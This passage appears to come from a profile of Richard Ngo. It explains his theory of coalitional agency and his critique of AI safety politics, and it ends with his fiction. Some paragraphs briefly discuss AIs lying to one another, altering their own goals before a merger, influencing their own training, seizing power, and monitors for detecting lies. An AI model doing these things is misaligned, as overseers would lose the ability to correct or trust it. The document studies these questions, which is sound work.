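X has the highest total if the subagents' utilities are added without weights. But the size of a utility function's units is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Tripling all the second subagent's utilities doesn't change its preferences, yet it gives Y the highest total.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that does not depend on the units. The bargainers choose the outcome that maximises

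(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. If a lottery gives X with probability p, the product is 10p × 4(1 − p) = 40p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Tripling the second scale changes the 40 to 120 and leaves the best p alone. The bargainers toss a coin, and on the original scales their expected utilities are 5 and 2.

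The group now strictly prefers the coin toss to X and also to Y. No expected utility maximiser can do this, because its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for X and Y, and an average of two numbers is never higher than both. A maximiser may prefer a coin toss for $2 or nothing to a certain $1, but it would never prefer that toss to a certain $2.

With weights of 2 and 5, X and Y would each score 20 for the group. The coin toss also scores 20, so the group has no reason to choose it over either one. This is the same fragile indifference as in Ngo's cake example.

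Allowing the group to prefer the toss means giving up the independence axiom, an assumption of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble with A among its prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place. The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom, arguing that rational agents should be able to make agreements that commit them to values such as fairness. Ngo builds on his argument.

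### Why honest reporting matters

These calculations assume that the group knows its members' utilities, when usually it can only ask them. In the example, the second subagent can turn X into Y simply by claiming to care three times as much. Nash's solution is immune to this exaggeration but not to other lies. If the second subagent falsely claims that it would get 2 without a deal, the bargainers maximise

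10p × (4(1 − p) − 2)

which is highest when p is one quarter. Y now has a 75% chance, and the lie has raised the second subagent's true expected utility from 2 to 3.

Ngo therefore looks for procedures that are "incentive-compatible", meaning that each participant does best by following them. The best-known example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If the cutter doesn't know what the chooser likes, the safest cut makes two pieces that the cutter values equally. Neither person has to report their utilities or trust the other.

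He lists other simple procedures. For example, each subagent could control one type of decision, or the group could pick a subagent at random each time. Subagents could also vote, or one of them could choose another to delegate to. In all of these, the subagents keep some power after joining the group, including over problems that none of them foresaw.

Ngo thinks the subagents would bargain over procedures for making decisions, because no realistic agent can list every possible situation. If they could, they could agree in advance on what to do in each one, and nothing would be wasted. He knows of little existing work on bargaining over procedures.

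Ngo acknowledges a drawback to this approach. A utility maximiser's behaviour is easy to summarise, because it does whatever best serves its goals given its beliefs. A set of voting rules and divided responsibilities has no beliefs or goals of its own, only those of its members, so it resembles Kulveit's contract and cannot yet serve as a member of a larger group.

### Coalitional agency

Ngo's proposed solution is coalitional agency, in which an agent is a coalition of subagents that keep their own goals. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals inside a larger agent. Depending on how strictly consistency is required, a subagent might be anything from some beliefs and desires about a single object to a whole ideology. In 2025 he published a rough sketch of how to reach coalitional agency by modifying active inference.

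He then replaces three parts of the usual theory with methods that give subagents less reason to lie.

| What the agent must do | Usual method | Ngo's replacement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what will happen | Average the predictions, weighted by confidence | Prediction market | Works only where events settle the bets |
| Choose a plan | Minimise expected free energy | Auction | A subagent might overbid to mislead its rivals |
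| Decide which goals to judge plans by | Average the evaluations, weighted by confidence | Vote | Rewards extreme opening positions |

A subagent can easily manipulate the weighted average by overstating its confidence. Suppose one subagent predicts 20 degrees with a weight of 3 and another predicts 30 degrees with a weight of 1. The average is 22.5. If the second subagent claims a weight of 9, the average rises to 27.5. In a prediction market, it would have to back its claimed confidence with bets and would lose influence if it was wrong. The market also rewards subagents for specialising and for noticing when two of the agent's beliefs contradict each other.

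A market works less well for choosing actions than for making predictions. A subagent that expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but one that wants the plan to happen needs control of every part. Ngo suggests that subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and then receive the reward it produces. They would not gain by bidding more than the reward they expect. He takes this idea from BRIA, a framework that the researcher Abram Demski helped develop. He describes the suggestion as a hunch, and says he is confused about how the method it replaces works.

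Subagents' values are even harder to combine, because no later event shows which subagent was right about what to want. Ngo favours random ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory to follow. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The agent can then judge a plan by how closely its likely results match these probabilities.

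With one vote each, the two subagents in the earlier example would vote for X and Y and get the same coin toss as in Nash's solution. If there is also a compromise, Z, worth 7 to the first and 3 to the second, both prefer it to the toss and have reason to agree to vote for it. But if the second keeps the agreement, the first can expect 8.5 instead of 7 by secretly voting for X. Likewise, if the first keeps it, the second can expect 3.5 instead of 3 by switching to Y. Because each does best by voting honestly when there is no deal, they need an enforceable deal to get Z.

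Ngo conjectures that the two routes "meet in the middle". He thinks ideal utility maximisers bargaining over decision procedures would often arrive at something like this combination of market, auction and vote. The coalition's market prices would be its beliefs, and the results of its votes would be its goals. It could join a larger coalition as an agent, as Kulveit requires.

Ngo's main evidence is a result by the researcher Andrew Critch. When utility maximisers with different beliefs share control of a system, under an efficient agreement they bet their influence on their disagreements, so those who predict well gain power. This resembles a prediction market and supports that part of the conjecture, but it gives no similar support to the auction or the vote.

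### How a coalition changes its members

Ngo had addressed how values change in *Coalitional agency*, which he posted in 2024, before he left OpenAI. He expects increasingly intelligent AIs to systematise their goals, replacing a disorganised set with fewer, simpler ones. At the extreme, an AI would pursue one simple goal that means nothing to people. But its existing goals have a reason to resist this change, since a goal the agent drops is unlikely to come back.

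Ngo treats the drive to systematise as one more party to the bargaining between subagents, so the outcome depends on history. A fairly stupid subagent could keep its influence over much cleverer ones because it secured a position early. Ngo compares this to his childhood goals, which he says still affect what he does. A subagent that is friendly to people might also gain influence because it could warn people about the other subagents, even if it never did.

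This requires agreements that last. Without them, the subagents who agreed on Z would go back to tossing a coin. But an agent's later versions may face strong pressure to break promises that its earlier, less intelligent versions made. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He wrote that working out whether this is enough is a central aim of the research.

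In *well foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, a sequel to the 2025 sketch, Ngo considers what makes a coalition healthy. One standard is coherence, or how far an agent acts as if it had consistent goals. Ngo adds "well-foundedness", which means that conflicts between subagents do not cause conflicts inside those subagents. In a well-founded company, for instance, two executives can fight for control without their employees having to take sides.

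Ngo gives North Korea as an example of a country that is coherent but poorly founded. Everyone follows one man's instructions, but dissent survives within families or in people's private thoughts. Ngo thinks such repression lowers the average result but also makes disasters less likely, so a milder form can be sensible for an agent that one bad loss would destroy. Letting subagents express what they want usually leads to better results but makes the agent more likely to break up.

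Conflict should sometimes spread, however. One reader pointed out that the body should fight cells taken over by a virus, and that employees should take sides if a manager is embezzling. Ngo wrote that he did not yet know how to define well-foundedness precisely, so the theory cannot distinguish these cases from ones where the spread of conflict is harmful.

*Aligning to Virtues* (2026) applies the same thinking to what companies should train AIs to value. Ngo argues that an AI devoted to particular outcomes has a reason to seize power, that fixed rules are too rigid, and that an obedient AI will help whoever controls it. He prefers AIs with virtues such as honesty and integrity. He sees virtues as traits that let many agents work together while strengthening the same traits in each other. For example, honest agents can trust one another, and they make honesty advantageous.

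Some readers replied that people agree on the names of virtues but not on how to apply them. Another asked who would select the virtues if not someone reasoning about consequences. Ngo answered that he would combine methods including deferring to the processes that produced existing virtues, letting different people try different virtues, and reasoning about their effects. He also conceded that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether alignment has worked.

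### The case for a single utility function

Many theorists would say that a competent agent must end up with one utility function, whatever it is made of. *Why Subagents?* describes the "coherence theorems" behind this view, according to which a system that doesn't maximise some utility function wastes resources and lets others exploit it.

The group that prefers a coin toss to both X and Y seems easy to exploit. Suppose it tosses the coin and gets X. It still prefers a toss to X, so it should be willing to pay a small fee to toss again, and then again. Garrabrant and Ngo recommend that the group avoid this by treating the first toss as binding, but then its choices depend on its past promises as well as its current options.

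The theorems are also less decisive than they sound, because they differ in how they treat an agent that has no preference between two options. If both subagents have a veto, the group will not swap X for Y or Y for X, because either trade would leave one of them worse off. The vetoes also prevent anyone from exploiting the group through a series of trades. The group behaves sensibly without a single utility function, although it may get stuck with whatever it starts with.

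A forum commenter objected more directly that two merging AIs should want a result that neither could improve on without hurting the other, and that the merged agents that achieve this are utility maximisers. They would need a coin toss only where no good compromise exists. The example supports this. Once Z is available, Nash's solution picks it, and so does the weighted sum with weights of 2 and 5, which totals 29 for Z and 20 for X or Y, so a group that chooses Z looks just like a utility maximiser.

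Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, and both lose. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who promises to consider the other's wishes. But the other spouse couldn't enforce the promise, so both sensibly prefer to keep some power and accept the losses.

The marriage example answers the objection for people and for any other agents that cannot commit themselves, but AIs might be able to. One commenter suggested that two AIs could jointly build a successor, each checking its code, and then hand over everything they own to it. Ngo thought this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, because nobody can read a large neural network's goals by checking its code. An AI could also change its real goals before the merger so that it could demand a larger share, for example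 by making itself angry whenever it lost out.

Others thought that advanced AIs could learn to reveal their internals to each other, or work out each other's goals from their history. Ngo doubted it, because as an AI got better at detecting lies, other AIs would also get better at lying. Nobody can settle this yet, but if AIs do learn to prove their goals to each other, the case for coalitions over a single maximiser becomes much weaker.

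Another commenter worried that if agents with simple, explicit goals merge most easily, the agents left out will have a reason to simplify their own goals to join the winning side, perhaps before they understand what they want. Ngo agreed that goals that others can understand make merging easier, and gave the example of companies, which can raise money and buy each other partly because shareholder value is such a simple aim. He was still optimistic, because the universe has plenty of resources to share and most agents don't want their goals simplified, which gives them a reason to cooperate to prevent a contest that rewards simple goals.

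### What the theory still lacks

Ngo called his 2025 sketch vague and tentative, and asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills. Coalitional agency has a conjecture and a list of parts, but not the exact assumptions and proof that Harsanyi's theorem has. Ngo has not shown that subagents would do best to be honest once the market, auction and vote operate together. Even if each part encourages honesty by itself, a subagent might lose money in the market on purpose to influence the vote.

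In the 2024 post he had listed several ways to make the idea precise, such as finding an axiom to replace independence, or showing that coalitions approximate a known bargaining solution when agreements are hard to enforce. He also wanted to know how a coalition avoids the decay common in old organisations, where every department gets a say in every decision.

A theory of this kind might also help with old puzzles about agents that reason about themselves. In the "five-and-ten" problem, an agent that can read its own code chooses between $5 and $10. If it proves that it will take the $5, then any claim about what happens if it takes the $10 counts as true in logic, including the claim that it would get nothing, so it may take the $5. Ngo suggested having a separate subagent value each option. The agent would choose correctly if the two subagents reasoned about each other in the right way,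 and he hopes his theory will eventually explain how they should do so.

Ngo wrote in 2026 that his research had recently moved towards much more foundational questions than he expected. He says the research organisation Resolution offered him a job working on them, then withdrew the offer because of his political statements. The offer suggests that other specialists take the programme seriously, but it isn't evidence that the theory is right.

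### Whether trained networks have subagents

Even a complete theory might not describe the AI systems that companies build. Sceptics accept that a language model can be described as a group of subagents, but doubt that this helps predict anything. The model's components have different abilities and tendencies, but they don't obviously want anything. Kulveit, however, argues that the first AGI will probably be a composite, roughly as a human mind is.

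Agency also may not look the same at every scale. Evolution selects whole animals, so the parts of one body survive or die together and are under strong pressure to cooperate, while separate animals often are not. Developers likewise usually train a language model as a single system. The whole animal or model is therefore a special level, because selection or training acts on it. Ngo's theory could still describe what companies, countries and minds have in common, but it would also need to specify what kind of selection each had been through.

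*Coalitional agency* also addresses the objection that an AI's goals cannot bargain over their future because they have no control over how training changes the network. Ngo expects AIs to gain some influence over training. They could select or create their own training data, choose what to explore, or persuade people to change the process. He concedes that treating subagents as aware of their situation is speculative, but finds it plausible for something as large as a worldview and less so for smaller parts.

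A critic who had heard Ngo speak at a conference challenged his view that agents need subagents to solve hard problems, especially those that require new concepts. The critic defended AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a single agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and Ngo thinks we can learn little from such ideals about agents that must invent concepts with limited resources. He agreed that subagents cannot keep dividing forever. Eventually the division reaches agents that deal only with very simple matters, and these may well maximise expected utility.

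Ngo hopes researchers will eventually be able to identify a network's subagents and monitor when each is active, which could reveal lies or unusual behaviour. Small subagents might still combine to do something that the larger ones gave no sign of, but he thinks even an AI much more intelligent than people would find it hard to arrange this deliberately. One reader asked him what observation would show whether his theory or a rival was correct. A good start would be to find stable subagents in a real network and use them to predict its behaviour better than a single set of goals does.

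## Richard Ngo on the politics of AI safety, and his fiction

Ngo wants his theory of agents to describe political movements as well as minds, and most of his political writing is about the AI safety movement. He argues that its members have often increased the dangers they meant to reduce, because they thought too little about power and institutions, including their own.

He first made the case before the US election of November 2024, at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time and has shaped much of AI safety. The published transcript, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), divides the history of both movements into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the basic ideas on blogs and in small institutes. In the second, they raised money and founded organisations.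 In the third, their actions affect whole countries, through safety summits, regulation and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

His argument about the third wave goes like this:

1. A start-up that fails does limited damage, so a movement that founds start-ups can gamble on a few great successes.
2. A movement that shapes regulation, or relations between the United States and China, can do enormous harm as well as enormous good.
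3. Politics has few clear rules that would warn such a movement when it was going wrong.
4. Its members therefore need good character and an understanding of how societies work, not just technical skill and ambition.

Ngo's cautionary example is environmentalism, which he said "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power. He told the audience to take this about 80% as strongly as he put it, but even that is too strong. One reader replied that oil, gas and coal companies caused climate change. Opposition to nuclear power may well have made climate change worse, though, which is enough to make environmentalism a cautionary example. Another reader, Raemon, objected that telling people to be virtuous doesn't tell them what to do, since it matters a lot which virtues they have.

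### Two fears about AI

Ngo explains current politics with two trends. Technology lets talented people affect far more of the world than they once could, and bureaucracy keeps growing. He thinks people who worry about the first trend tend to fear that AI will bring anarchy, while people who worry about the second tend to fear that AI will concentrate power.

| | Fear of anarchy | Fear of concentrated power |
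|---|---|---|
| Typical danger | Terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon | A few officials or executives control everyone's AI |
| Usual remedy | Central control | Openness and decentralisation |
| Who leans this way, according to Ngo | Democrats and East Coast elites | Republicans and West Coast elites |
| How the remedy could backfire | A tyrant or a misaligned AI takes over the controls | Dangerous tools spread too widely to control |

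Some of his evidence on bureaucracy was poor. He blamed regulation for Europe's slow growth, using a graph on which the American economy grew 55% from 2000 to 2022 and the European Union's grew 35%. A popular reply to Ngo's talk pointed out that the American population had grown about 20% in that time and the EU's about 5%. Growth per person was therefore almost identical:

1.55 / 1.20 ≈ 1.29 and 1.35 / 1.05 ≈ 1.29.

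A follow-up in the same discussion added that western and northern EU countries, which Americans usually have in mind when they complain about European regulation, are about as productive as the United States. This weakens Ngo's story about bureaucracy, but people can reasonably hold either fear without relying on that story.

Readers also criticised his description of Elon Musk as someone who wanted to decentralise control over information. One cited reports that Musk's chatbot, Grok, had been told to disregard sources accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. Ngo disputed that this showed Musk's own intentions, but conceded that he should have distinguished a group's platform from its motives. He wrote that it might be more accurate to say people favour decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves. This makes his worry about concentrated power more convincing but weakens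 his division of the two camps.

### Safety as a reason to concentrate power

To stop dangerous people from using AI, someone has to decide who may use the best systems and for what. Whoever decides could also shape how a whole country gets its information, much more flexibly than by adjusting a social media feed. That person, or an AI that gains the same control, may have bad aims. Ngo concludes that central control, even when adopted for safety, could prepare the way for the takeover it is supposed to prevent.

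He still sees a role for governments in AI. His model is the US Constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and tyranny, and he thinks AI rules need checks and balances that both camps can trust. An agency that only approves or vetoes new systems would not be enough. He also wants people to explore governing with AI, such as asking it for a neutral opinion in a political dispute, though he admitted that he did not know what this would look like. Both sides would first have to trust the AI's neutrality, which is partly an alignment problem.

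By 2026, Ngo thought companies had already misused the word "safety". In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he examined an early Anthropic paper on reducing harmful output. He judged three of its six categories of harm, such as reinforcing social biases, to be ideological, and two more to be common pretexts for censorship. He considered only one, leaking personal information, clearly non-partisan. The categories are open to political abuse, but companies also had non-political reasons for filtering. According to Ngo, OpenAI's early work on filtering began partly because users were getting GPT-2 to write child pornography.

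One critic of the 2025 talk, Noosphere89, agreed that more cooperation was needed but thought survival might still require restricting open models or centralising AI development. Ngo's argument can't rule this out. It shows that central control has a drawback its supporters should consider, but the benefits might outweigh it.

### How a movement brings about what it fears

In an earlier essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo described a loop in which people try to control others, the attempt backfires, and they become more worried and seek still more control. He would rather they contributed to a coalition that grows as AI improves and more people become concerned. In his talk, he compared the AI safety community to first responders, who are essential but will botch the job if they try to do all of it.

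His 2026 essays examine a different mistake, which he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". The first of them, *What just happened?* (2026), uses an email from Altman to Musk about founding OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The general pattern is:

1. Someone who fears powerful AI decides that it will arrive whatever they do.
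2. Their own contribution then seems too small to matter, and they would rather make it themselves than leave it to someone careless.
3. But few people take powerful AI seriously early on, and many of those who do reason the same way, so together they make a large difference.
4. They therefore bring powerful AI closer while believing they have changed very little.

Ngo calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". A commenter offered a simpler explanation for what happened: capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race to build it. If so, the field may have had no better option.

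Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. But he argues that nobody should trust the field with great power, because it planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, largely did the reverse and has not held anyone accountable. If capabilities would have raced ahead anyway, the outcome would be weak evidence about the field's judgement, though its reluctance to discuss the outcome would still count against it.

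### Why one result can be both alignment and capabilities research

People in AI safety usually distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, which makes AI able to do more. Ngo thinks this distinction has lost most of its meaning. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer.

OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had learned only from examples of good answers. This is an alignment result, because the smaller model was better at giving people what they asked for. It is also a commercial breakthrough, because a company could please its users more with a model about 135 times smaller, and researchers could not have produced the alignment benefit without the commercial one.

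The same methods led to ChatGPT. One of its direct predecessors was WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Saunders and Jacob Hilton worked on WebGPT, and some of its developers saw it as alignment work because a model that looks things up might be more honest. ChatGPT's launch then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if it had learned only from good conversations. The InstructGPT result is evidence against this, though the researcher Beth Barnes noted that it probably overstates the method's advantage, because the model was trained to please the raters. Raters' preference for a model's answers also doesn't mean that the model knows more or reasons better.

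Christiano also argued that holding back would create an "overhang", in which companies neglect easy improvements for years and then make them all at once. Ngo replies that people used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. He recalls that Altman said faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories. Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu that Altman has "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode", and that people are shocked when he switches between them.

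The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied to Ngo at length. He agreed that the line between alignment and capabilities is artificial, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so even good alignment work will make the products more valuable. In his view, the harm has to be weighed against benefits such as AIs that mostly refrain from causing havoc and that write out their reasoning in readable language. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and would rethink his career if someone showed that those choices had made things worse.

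Ngo answered that nobody can reliably make that calculation, and that much of what has gone well was luck. He liked his critic's comparison to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians but also make their army more effective. Ngo wrote that if people trying to prevent the First World War had designed weapons so precise that they attracted vast new investment, their movement would no longer have had any way to tell its sincere members from those making excuses.

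### Choosing where to work

Ngo still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, but would no longer promote "alignment research" in general. He gives people three standards for judging a job or a project:

- **Choose as if for many people.** Someone deciding whether to join an AI company should ask what would happen if everyone with similar views did the same. Ngo thinks this would discourage people from joining a company they consider unethical in order to limit the harm it does.
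- **State what would change your mind.** A researcher who joins because the company promises not to lead the race should say so publicly, then admit it if the company starts to lead.
- **Be willing to give up money, prestige or power.** Ngo regards standing up to powerful people as much better evidence of integrity than giving to charity.

Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the front of the race. Coxon left Anthropic within weeks, citing the competition between companies. Ngo also accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale, but retracted the claim when readers produced new evidence.

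Ngo favours research that aims at deep scientific understanding, including the theory of agents and some attempts to explain how trained networks work. He has an interest in this conclusion, since his own theory of coalitional agency is work of this kind. His Anthropic critic thought that practical uses were a better test of whether an insight was real, and that Ngo was too confident he could recognise progress without them.

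A member of a Prague research group that also studies agents made of smaller agents raised a more practical difficulty. In early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of these ideas and got almost no credit for its restraint, while it struggled to raise money and keep staff. Ngo holds up Kokotajlo as an example of integrity, but if Kokotajlo had had even more integrity, he might never have joined OpenAI, and few people would have heard of him.

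Ngo accepted that this applied to him too. He thought almost all the value of their time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with powerful people acting in bad faith, and that most alignment researchers there had become worse at it. He also said he deserved little credit for leaving, because the main cause was the end of Brundage's team. He hopes a small community can learn to reward people for turning down jobs. Another reader doubted that strict principles would prevent self-deception, since people can choose convenient principles too. Someone replied that once a community has settled on its principles, they are at least harder to change than a forecast of consequences.

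### Those who would regulate first

*Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (2026), a reply to Ngo, agreed that the field had been politically naive but said he was repeating the mistake by trying to fix it with better norms. It argued that governments may soon be willing to act and that safety researchers should have enforceable rules ready, including rules for an "obviously-needed pause". It also said that even a flawed regulator has more influence than "a better-normed blog post".

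Campaigners have some evidence that lawmakers will listen to a direct approach. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reported that his group, ControlAI, had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. He said the people who had warned him about "downside risks" were wrong. But a campaign that wins lawmakers' signatures can still lead to a bad law, which is what Ngo fears.

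Ngo thinks a pause could be extremely good, and he admires the courage of those who campaign for one more than he admires the rest of the field. He rejects the argument that pausing too early would use up the chance to pause later. But he thinks a pause could easily be done very badly, and that campaigners don't reliably distinguish plans that lead towards dictatorship from plans that don't. The only governance goal he considers reliable enough to plan around is justified trust between rivals, such as AI companies or the United States and China.

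This is where he differs most from Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the two countries might build such trust, and the project shares Ngo's fear of a single winner. But the deal would give governments power over chips, robots and research methods, and the project assumes that America will use that power wisely. Ngo thinks safety advocates most need to work out what happens when a government uses such power unwisely.

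Ngo and Kokotajlo also disagree about how soon AI will advance. Ngo does not expect improvements in software alone to produce an intelligence explosion, and he advises researchers to panic less about short timelines. Kokotajlo now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If Kokotajlo is right, there is no time to build a new scientific community before governments have to act. METR's November findings at Anthropic, published after Ngo's essay, support Kokotajlo's view of the current pace of progress but don't settle whether software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion.

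### *The Gentle Romance*

Ngo also writes science fiction. Encour Press published his first collection in December 2025. In *Book Announcement*, Ngo (2025) described it as 22 stories about people struggling to hold on to their identities, and said he had revised most of the stories from versions he had posted online.

In "Lentando", according to the publisher's summary of *The Gentle Romance* (2025), a "zero-knowledge" consultant uses what her deleted selves left behind to work out a secret dangerous enough to upset the world order. Presumably clients trust her because the self that learns their secrets is deleted after the job. An essay could ask whether she is responsible for what those selves knew, while a story can put the reader in her position, reconstructing her own past from clues and deciding what to do about it. The premise also raises a political problem, because an arrangement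 that keeps every client's secret safe may prevent anyone from noticing what the secrets reveal together.

The title story is about a lonely man who finds a profound connection through his neural interface, a device that links his brain to a computer. A connection this close could change what he wants, and so change the standard he uses to judge whether it is good for him. Fiction can show this change step by step, making each step seem reasonable, while an essay would probably list the benefits and dangers of such devices from the outside.

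John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and former colleague of Ngo's, praised the book's depth in a quotation the publisher used. In Recomendo's *Rewarding sci-fi book*, Kevin Kelly admired its technically plausible scenarios and consistent worlds, and found "more insights per page" than in any book he had read for a long while. Barker read it after seeing Kelly's recommendation. In *The Gentle Romance*, a review on his own website, he wrote that he didn't think he had understood a single story and felt bad about it.
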